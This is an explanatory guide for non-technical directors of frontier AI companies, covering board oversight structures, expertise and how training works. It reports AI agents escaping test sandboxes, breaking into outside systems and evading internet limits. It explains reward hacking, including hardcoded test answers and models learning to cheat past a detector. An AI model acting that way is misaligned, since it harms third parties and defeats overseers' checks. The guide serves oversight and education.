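# How Much Machine Learning a Director of a Frontier AI Company Needs to Know

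## What outside directors of frontier AI companies are asked to judge

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Like other corporations, it answers to a board of directors, a small group that oversees management. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and can dismiss top executives, but it does not run the business. When Anthropic explained its governance to outsiders, it also began with the board's role in selecting and overseeing the leadership team.

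Some directors are also executives. Dario Amodei, for example, is both Anthropic's chief executive and a member of its board. An outside director holds no executive post and has usually made a career elsewhere, in another company, in government or at a university. Boards have outside directors because managers are poor judges of their own work, but outside directors know about the company mainly what it tells them. At a frontier AI company, much of that information comes in technical briefings, in which management, staff or an outside evaluator reports to the board on how the company trained a model, what the model can do and how it behaves. Many directors have to act on these briefings without ever having trained a model themselves.

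Events at OpenAI in 2023 showed how much a board depends on this flow of information. On November 17, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety. People still argue over the details. Technical knowledge alone would not have restored that trust, but a director who can read the evidence depends a little less on the candour of the person presenting it.

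### How a technical briefing reaches the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, commits the company to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the ways the company's models might cause a catastrophe, the test results relevant to each, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

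Staff specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. After deciding, they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

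Directors therefore ordinarily read the report after management has made its decision, and their job is to review that decision. The exception is when what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. In this kind of analysis, management accepts that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but argues that rivals' models already impose most of it, so one more model adds little. A director who cannot recognise this argument in the middle of a long document may not notice that the decision needed the board's approval.

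The board may finish reviewing a report before outside reviewers have commented on it. The policy makes a full external review automatic only when a report covers models above a high threshold (roughly, models that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress) and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of all or part of a report, which the company has committed to carry out, publicly or privately. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board's own. The board also gets a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

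### The board committee in the White House Accord

A wider agreement now asks for a similar chain of reporting at several companies. On September 29, 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary document. (The title makes no claim about what today's systems can do. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

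*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams that run them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

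That last duty is harder than it sounds. If staff report in March that a model tried to reach the open internet during a test, and in May that it no longer does, the committee has to find out whether the model or the test changed, and a summary slide will look the same in both cases.

The Accord gives the committee little help with this. Neither Mascellino's account nor Business Standard's mentions any requirement for what members should know. Business Standard notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they do, directors have no agreed standard for judging a result. The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when agreeing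 to open its labs to four outside assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

### Who reads the reports

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker counts seven board seats, four of which the trust can fill.

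An October 2026 Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, named the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither made his career in machine-learning research, though Narasimhan, as head of a drug company, has long practice in acting on other people's technical evidence. The trustees, who receive the same Risk Reports, have similarly varied backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, is a global health leader. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists among the others Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

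OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it oversees safety and security practices in both. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning researcher. When he joined the board, OpenAI described him as a professor and director of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work included automated ways of evaluating how robust AI models are. He sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, whose products he reviews.

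In September 2026, Paul Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to the foundation's notice. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less exactly that he was joining both boards. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. While there, he contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

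In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. He said AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. A director without his training will sometimes have to work with estimates this uncertain, even from people who know the field as well as anyone.

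Committees also differ in what they can do about a briefing. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The committee therefore holds a veto, which its members will use only if they see a reason to. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves the ordinary decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

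### What 2026 put in front of them

Incidents in 2026 give a fair idea of what these committees have to judge. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

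OpenAI responded on August 18 by announcing a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a second pause in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. A pause is easier for a director to follow than a restart, which requires the committee to decide whether the new safeguards deal with the cause.

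Between the two pauses, OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. It was the company's first model to reach that level, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later. In a case like this, a committee has to judge what the test results imply about attacks on real systems, and which safeguards would make a release acceptable despite those results. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the company had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised it to do.

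The people who oversee these decisions can later have to answer for them. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro quoted the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest this allegation, but it suggests how closely outsiders may examine what the company knew and when.

### Six terms and an example briefing

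Almost every technical briefing uses the terms "model", "parameter" and "token". A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark.

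Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. The term matters to a director because a company may test one checkpoint and release a later one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

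The following briefing is invented and its figures describe no real model, but it has the length and tone of a single slide that a board might see.

1. "Pretraining used three times the compute of the last model, and loss fell as predicted."
2. "Most of the new ability comes from reinforcement learning; reward hacking fell from 8% to 2%."
3. "The next run, at ten times the compute, will be an incremental step."
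4. "The model passed 99.5% of 2,000 alignment tests, so we expect the same in deployment."
5. "It finished the network-attack exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, against 0 of 10 before; we see no discontinuity."

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Loss measures how wrong its predictions are. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, such as tampering with a software test instead of writing code that passes it. Alignment tests check whether the model behaves as its developers want. The network-attack exercise is a simulated break-in to a computer network, and "no discontinuity" means that staff think the new result continues the earlier trend.

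Each line also implies a request. The first encourages the board to believe that the company understands its own training process, and the second that a known kind of misbehaviour is disappearing. The third prepares the directors for a very large bill. Accepting the fourth leaves them little reason to delay the release, and accepting the fifth leaves them little reason to tighten security before it.

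Suppose every figure on the slide is accurate and the staff who wrote it are honest. Some of its conclusions may still not follow from the figures, and the wording doesn't show which. Could an outside director with no background in machine-learning research tell which conclusions to challenge?

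## Literacy, conceptual fluency and expertise

A director needs the right kind of understanding to challenge the right lines of that slide, and the phrase "AI literacy" covers at least four kinds: knowing the words, explaining the ideas, judging the claims people make in the field, and doing the research. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, so a board that asks only whether its members are "literate" won't learn much.

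### Four kinds of understanding

Literacy means recognising a field's terms and using them correctly. One way to test it is to give the director ten sentences, some of which misuse a term, and ask her to mark those. She should mark "Loss rose steadily, so the model's predictions were improving", because a rising loss means worse predictions. If she doesn't, she fails the test, however comfortable she sounds in conversation.

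Explaining the ideas of machine learning takes more than knowing its terms. A director has to say in her own words how something works and infer a consequence that no one has explained to her. For example, a researcher could ask her what would happen to a benchmark score if the test questions had leaked into the training data. She passes if she can say that the score would rise without the model getting better at new questions, and explain why. Conceptual fluency is the ability to use a field's terms and explain its ideas without having done research in it.

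Judging claims means telling well-supported claims from poorly supported ones when no textbook settles the matter. The test for this could use twenty claims from old technical briefings that later work has confirmed or overturned. The director says which ones she would have trusted and why, and some researchers do the same. She passes if she comes close to their score. Her reasons matter too, because a director who distrusts everything will catch every false claim but also reject every true one.

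Doing machine learning research means adding to the field. A person shows she can do this by picking an open question, writing down the answer she expects, running the experiment and getting a result that another team can reproduce. The written prediction is part of the test because research experience includes seeing one's own expectations fail.

A board needs each member to have minimum working literacy, meaning just enough understanding to follow a technical briefing and notice when a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. Not every member needs to pass all four tests. But even minimum literacy takes some judgement as well as fluency, which raises the question of whether people can judge claims well in a field where they have never worked. The best-known attempt to answer it comes from a sociologist who spent decades among physicists.

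### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins of Cardiff University, who studied gravitational wave scientists, and his colleague Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Interactional expertise is mastery of a field's language, gained through long immersion in the talk of its specialists. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to the field. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) said that he could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to a paper, but he thought he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements, as managers of technical projects and reviewers of scientific papers must.

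Collins tested this in an experiment that made the news in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field each answered them. The organisers sent both sets of answers, without names, to nine other gravitational-wave physicists and asked which were Collins's. Seven said they could not tell. The other two thought Collins was the physicist.

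This was a small experiment on one man, and the organisers made it easier in some respects. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledged in *Expertise Revisited I* that the questioner could not ask for mathematics or about anyone's personal history, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Collins had never practised the judges' field, but he discussed its technical substance in a way they could not distinguish from their own. This does not show that he could have done their jobs.

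People make many technical decisions by talking. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins described sitting in on such meetings, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation. Participants did no calculations or experiments there, and at most reported the results of earlier ones. A board's safety committee works in much the same way, so this evidence suggests that a director with no research experience could in principle become a good judge of what she hears.

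This took a great deal of time, though. Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He went to nearly every conference and workshop they held. An outside director who sees the technical staff for a few days each quarter will have far less contact with them than Collins had with the physicists.

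The skill also goes out of date. In 2015 Collins took a new test of eight questions, marked by four gravitational-wave physicists. He scored 25 out of 32, and three of their colleagues averaged 27. When asked why anyone would build a detector underground, he gave the main reason that specialists would have given ten years earlier, and he was sure that the physicists had it wrong. Specialists had since changed their minds, and he had missed the change because he no longer attended their meetings. Machine learning probably changes faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a director who took a good course two years ago may also be out of date without knowing it.

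The 2015 test also included three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department as the gravitational-wave specialists. They averaged 19, barely ahead of the 17 scored by two social scientists who knew the field mainly through Collins's work. With so few people the exact scores mean little, but the result is a warning to any board that relies on its resident scientist or engineer to cover AI, because expertise in a neighbouring field may not help much.

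Some scholars think Collins and Evans claim too much. *On interactional expertise* objects that their category puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. Ribeiro, whose work they discuss, found that people with deeper practical involvement tended to understand a field better. Collins and Evans reply that people who do more of the practice also hear more of the talk, so the finding cannot show whether they learned from the practice or the talk. That is a fair reply, but it also means the finding does not support their own view. They accept that they may be wrong in their strongest claim, that talk alone can in principle bring someone level with practitioners in any test of language.

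Collins and Evans themselves worry about an "interactional expertise lite" that people claim simply by invoking the phrase. *Developing a Theoretical Scaffolding for Interactional Competence* offers a more modest category for humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists and aim to become conversational and knowledgeable without becoming interactional experts. For most outside directors, this is a more realistic ambition than matching Collins.

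### What the years of contact teach

Much of what Collins picked up was tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write all of it down, and which newcomers acquire mainly by spending time with those who have it. His favourite example is a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found a link between gamma-ray bursts and the gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. The paper looked important, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had so little credibility left that his colleagues ignored the paper, and an outsider could not have learned this by reading it, however carefully.

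Machine learning has plenty of tacit knowledge too. Suppose a team reports that a change in its training method raised a model's score on a 100-question benchmark from 50% to 56%. Any textbook will tell the reader to check that both models faced the same questions. A researcher who has been fooled before will also consider problems the team didn't think to mention. Perhaps the team trained five versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and reported the best. If each version would get half of such questions right in the long run, chance will typically move its score by about five points, and the best of five will average about 56%, so the whole gain could be luck. Or perhaps the scoring program was rejecting correct answers that ended in a stray blank line, and someone fixed it after seeing the new model's results but never rescored the old one.

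Each of these traps is easy to describe once pointed out, and a careful lab will have a checklist. But a training run involves hundreds of small choices, and nobody can recheck them all. Researchers need a tacit sense of which ones to suspect in a particular run, and they mostly develop it by finding that their own results were wrong.

An argument Collins had in 2000 shows how far a person without that experience can get. He was pressing Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, on whether Barish's team understood the noise in gravitational-wave detectors well enough to build ones four kilometres long. Barish made a strong case that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the level required, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

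Collins asked what configuration the prototype had been running in, and whether it was "power-recycled", an arrangement that builds up more light inside the instrument. It was not, and the large detectors would need to be. Could some noise depend on the configuration? "Of course", said Barish, though he thought it would be noise of a boring kind that hard work could remove, and no fundamental obstacle. When Collins and Evans reprinted the exchange, they kept an aside in which Collins invited readers to guess his next question before reading on. Those who could not, he wrote, knew less than he did, even if his clear explanations had made them feel otherwise. (Psychologists have studied that feeling in experiments, which belong to a later section.)

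Anybody can ask the general form of his question, which is whether you took the measurement under the conditions that will apply later. He needed his years of experience to know that power recycling was the condition to ask about.

Collins did not think that doing well in the argument entitled him to overrule Barish, who was responsible for the decision. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, generalise the point by separating the technical side of a decision, which concerns what is true, from the political side, which concerns preferences and priorities. They imagine a case in which strong gravitational waves, which physicists have good reason to think do not exist, would cause cancer in people who live near power lines. This would not make the waves any more likely to exist, but a small doubt that physicists could reasonably ignore in their own work would now matter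 to whoever was responsible for public health.

A director is in something like that second position. She has to find out how much doubt remains about a figure such as a 2% misbehaviour rate, then decide whether that doubt is acceptable given what the company wants to do next. It is not her job to establish whether the rate is really 2%.

### Three directors hear one line

Suppose three outside directors hear in the second line of the example briefing that reward hacking fell from 8% to 2%. A former ambassador knows the term, a retired judge can explain it, and an engineer has measured reward hacking in models she trained herself.

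The ambassador knows that reward hacking is a kind of cheating, so he asks whether 2% is low enough and when it will reach zero. Both questions are reasonable, but he takes the 2% and the zero for granted, and the staff can answer with a target and a date.

The judge understands that reinforcement learning rewards shortcuts too, so he asks what the team changed to make them rarer. The staff say they built a detector, a program that reads each attempt and flags suspected cheating, and that training now penalises the attempts it flags. This makes sense to the judge. But a good explanation of why the measured rate of cheating should have fallen is easy to mistake for evidence that cheating itself has fallen.

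The engineer asks whether the team used that same detector to produce the 8% and the 2%. A model penalised by a detector can learn to cheat less or to cheat in ways the detector misses, and the measured rate falls in both cases. Suppose the old and new models both cheat in 10% of attempts. If the detector catches eight in ten of the old model's cheats, the measured rate is 8%. If it catches only two in ten of the new model's subtler cheats, the measured rate is 2%. The figures on the slide would be accurate, but the new model would cheat as often as the old one. So she asks to see a random sample of the attempts the detector did not flag. She also asks how the model behaves on tasks that have no honest solution, where any success must be a hack. Because she has done this before, she has some idea of what such checks usually reveal.

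The definition alone could have led the judge most of the way to asking, "How do you count it, and what would your count miss?" Anyone who counts unintended routes to a good score must first be able to recognise one. This is Collins's question about the prototype, applied to another setting. Asking it takes no research experience, only the habit of asking how a witness came to know something, which a judge should have.

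He would have more trouble with the reply. If the staff said they had used the same detector both times, he might well be reassured, since measuring two things the same way is normally good practice, but the engineer would see that answer as the problem.

Experience from other fields can also help. Someone who has run drug trials would probably ask how many attempts lay behind each percentage. If the detector flagged four attempts out of 50 before and one out of 50 now, chance could easily account for the difference. Collins and colleagues call expertise that a person carries from one field into another "referred". One of their examples is a manager who has learned from dealing with scientists elsewhere that advocates of an approach tend to make it sound simple and ready to use, and who knows when to discount this. But they think the newcomer also needs interactional expertise in the new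 field for anything that depends on its details.

Understanding a statement, knowing what would make it false, and knowing how likely it is to be false are different abilities. A director understands line 2 if she knows that the team counted cheating in two of every hundred attempts, down from eight. The improvement this implies would be false if the count now misses more cheating than it did before. How likely that is depends on how often reported falls of this kind have held up when somebody checked them by another method. A fluent director can work out the meaning and, with some effort, what could be wrong, but she has to get the odds from a record of past cases or from people who have seen enough of them.

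## How pretraining and post-training make a model

The retired judge who heard that reward hacking had fallen from 8% to 2% asked a good question, but he accepted a bad answer because he did not know what happens to a model when its developers train it against a detector. To understand that, he needs a rough picture of the whole training process. Developers build a model in two stages, pretraining (line 1 of the example briefing) and post-training (line 2). In post-training, the model learns to give useful answers, follow rules and finish tasks.

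### Predicting the next token

Pretraining needs a very large amount of text. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act. The summary does not break the total down by training stage. The text came from the public web, partner organisations, users of products such as ChatGPT (subject to their privacy settings), professionals who helped create examples, and OpenAI's earlier models.

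Software first splits the text into tokens. The model then takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text reads "The committee meets every" and the next token is "quarter". The model might give 50% to "month", 20% to "quarter", 20% to "year" and 10% to all other tokens combined.

The loss on this token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, which here is −ln(0.20), or 1.61. If the model had given "quarter" 90%, the loss would have been 0.11, and at 1% it would have been 4.61. The loss is therefore much higher when the model is confidently wrong than when it is unsure.

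Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The model computes a score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Calculus shows that the score for "quarter", which got 20%, should go up in proportion to the remaining 80%. The other scores should go down, each in proportion to the probability it received, so "month" falls more than "year". The training program cannot set the scores directly, so it makes a tiny change to each of the billions of parameters that produce them. Afterwards "quarter" might get 22%, for a loss of 1.51.

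The program repeats this across the whole collection of text. The text already contains the right answer to every prediction, so nobody has to label it, which is why developers can use so much of it.

The loss in a briefing is an average over many tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the true token at that point. If four true tokens got 90%, 50%, 20% and 2%, their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 3.91, and the average is 1.58. Engineers usually report the average loss on held-out text, which they kept out of the training data so that the model could not have memorised it.

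### What a lower loss leaves open

A director who sees only the average loss cannot tell whether a model has improved slightly on every token or greatly on a few. Suppose the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98. The probability the model gives to each actual next token may have risen by a fiftieth, say from 20% to 20.4%. The loss would fall by the same amount if that probability rose from 10% to 74% on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. Those few tokens might be the answers to sums, the moves in chess games or the working parts of code for breaking into computers.

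Pretraining loss still partly predicts skill. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained and post-trained small models, then fitted curves relating pretraining loss to later success on reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss solved more of the tasks. But the researchers had chosen the tasks in advance, and the curves covered one family of models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so a board can learn little from them about an ability that nobody thought to test.

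Loss is an even weaker guide to disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. The web contains honest advice and scam emails, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both. Getting better at predicting scam emails doesn't make a model more inclined to send them, though it gives the model more of the ability it would need. The data developers include does matter for disposition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra attributes the model's alignment improvements partly to the composition of its pretraining data, an effect that a loss figure would not show.

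Text written by AI models tends to be more predictable than text written by people, and OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If a company scored its new model on a mixture with more AI-written text than it used for the old one, the loss could also fall without any improvement in the model. The two losses are comparable only if the company measured both models on the same held-out text.

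### Line 1: "loss fell as predicted"

The first line of the example briefing reads: "Pretraining used three times the compute of the last model, and loss fell as predicted."

If the comparison was fair, a director may infer that the run probably went as planned, since bad data or a software fault would often make the loss differ from what was expected. She may also infer that the staff can forecast this one quantity from compute, using fitted formulas called scaling laws, and that the new model predicts text like that in the test better than the old one does.

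She can't infer from the line that the staff predicted the model's abilities. The mistake is easy to make because "as predicted" ends a sentence about the whole of pretraining, so it sounds like a judgment of the model. She also can't conclude that last year's safety tests are enough for this year's model, or that tripling the compute made it three times as good at anything.

The director should ask the staff which abilities they predicted before the run and where they were wrong. A good answer refers to a list written before the run and includes at least one wrong prediction. If the staff talk about the loss instead, they probably made no such list, and she should ask how they decided which dangerous abilities to test for.

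### Turning a predictor into an assistant

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. If someone types "What is the capital of Australia?", it may answer, or it may write five more quiz questions, since quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training makes it answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers as typically alternating between training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications, so post-training is a long series of adjustments. Developers rely mainly on four techniques.

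Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first in post-training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining. The model's answers become more like the examples, including their faults. Some examples come from specialists. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to produce data representing office work for Astra. Other examples come from older models, and training on them may pass on those models' bad habits.

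It is hard to write a perfect answer to every prompt, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices. First the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks one. After many such comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts for the choices people made. The usual formula is:

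P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score, r(A), exceeds B's score, r(B). The e in the formula is about 2.718. With equal scores the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 73%, as it is for scores of 12 and 11. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. If the person picked A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

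Developers then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those the raters compared. The reward model's scores also reflect what raters chose, and raters can choose a false answer. If they tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will score confidence highly, and the main model will learn to sound more confident whether or not it is right.

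Comparing answers by hand is slow, and it leaves the raters' reasons unrecorded. Developers can also train a model on written principles, such as "do not claim to have run a test that you did not run". They have a model judge which answers follow the principles, and its judgments replace or supplement the human ones.

A company can also give a finished model rules in its instructions, and a director should know whether a safety figure was measured with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports tests on office tasks in which ambiguous requests made mistakes easy. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of the tasks. The rate fell to 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care over actions that could cause harm,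 and its rates were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Users get the policy by default, so the rates with it better reflect the product they use.

### Learning from tasks that a computer can check

Line 2 of the briefing is mostly about reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, which researchers often call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Code can come with unit tests, small programs that run it on particular inputs and check the results.

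Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (their reward minus the average), and the tokens in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. The next eight attempts will, on average, look more like the two that passed. Over a very large number of tasks, the model comes to favour whatever steps lead to a pass.

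Many of those steps are in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In developers' experience, a longer chain of thought often helps a model try different approaches and catch its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more likely whenever it leads to a pass.

Post-training changes what the model's probabilities represent. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. If 70% of the answers in the training text said ten cents, a pretrained model with the lowest possible loss would give "ten" a probability of 70%, because it has to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards only "five", so after enough of it the model answers "five", even if most answers in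 its training text were "ten".

Astra still predicts text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities, but a director would be wrong to conclude that it can only repeat what people have already written. On release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240, so Astra's training text could not have contained a proof of the new one.

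A director who thinks a model only imitates its training text will also misunderstand why models misbehave. A model can learn to cheat because cheating passed the tests and training reinforced it, in which case the tests are the problem. He may instead conclude that the model must have read about cheating and that the cure is to remove such text from the data, which may help only a little. He may also assume that ability rises only when the company pays for another enormous pretraining run, and so ignore months of reinforcement learning on the model he approved last year.

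### How much of the new ability comes from post-training

Developers publish little about how much each stage of training contributes to a model's abilities. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, without saying how much each contributed. The available figures concern compute and come from smaller projects. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking: Energy Use and Environmental Impact of LMs Beyond Pretraining* (2026) accounts for every stage of its authors' language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of total compute, excluding some data generation done in advance. The authors expect that share to grow and urge developers to report the resources used at each stage.

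The best split between the stages may also shift as companies spend more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, for a fixed compute budget, final performance was best when about 20% went to reinforcement learning for models of 50 million parameters, and about 28% for models of 680 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so this trend can't give a reliable figure for them, though its direction matches expectations from the larger project.

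A share of compute is not a share of ability, and the second is hard even to define. Suppose a company improves both its pretrained model and its reinforcement learning, and then tests all four combinations on the same set of tasks. The scores here are invented:

| | Old reinforcement learning | New reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretrained model | 30% | 36% |
| New pretrained model | 40% | 60% |

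The score has risen by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. If staff count the new pretrained model first, it adds 10 points and the new reinforcement learning adds 20, so most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. If they count the new reinforcement learning first, it adds 6 points and the new pretrained model adds 24, so most of the gain comes from pretraining. Both calculations are correct. Each improvement adds more when the other is already in place, and whichever one staff count last gets the credit for that extra gain. A company may also never run the new reinforcement learning on the old pretrained model, since it would have to pay for new training on a model it is about to retire.

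### How a model cheats on a test

Automatic checks make it easy to reward a model for its code, but *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes that models can hack rewards based on unit tests if developers do not design those rewards carefully.

Suppose the task is to write a program that gives the number of days in any month. Three tests check it: February 2024 should give 29, February 2023 should give 28, and April 2025 should give 30. A correct solution works out the leap years. A hack checks for those three inputs and returns the expected numbers, so it passes every test but is useless for any other month. It earns the same reward as the correct solution, so training makes that kind of hack more likely.

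Hidden tests can help catch cheating, but a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug. For example, an honest solution that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass the three visible tests but fail a hidden one on February 1900, which had 28 days. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point and uses a monitor, a separate program that examines each solution along with both sets of tests and classifies it as a hack or not. The paper defines the hacking rate as confirmed cheats divided by all solutions that passed the visible tests. By that measure, one small model trained for the study in an environment where cheating was possible reached 41% on a different set of coding problems.

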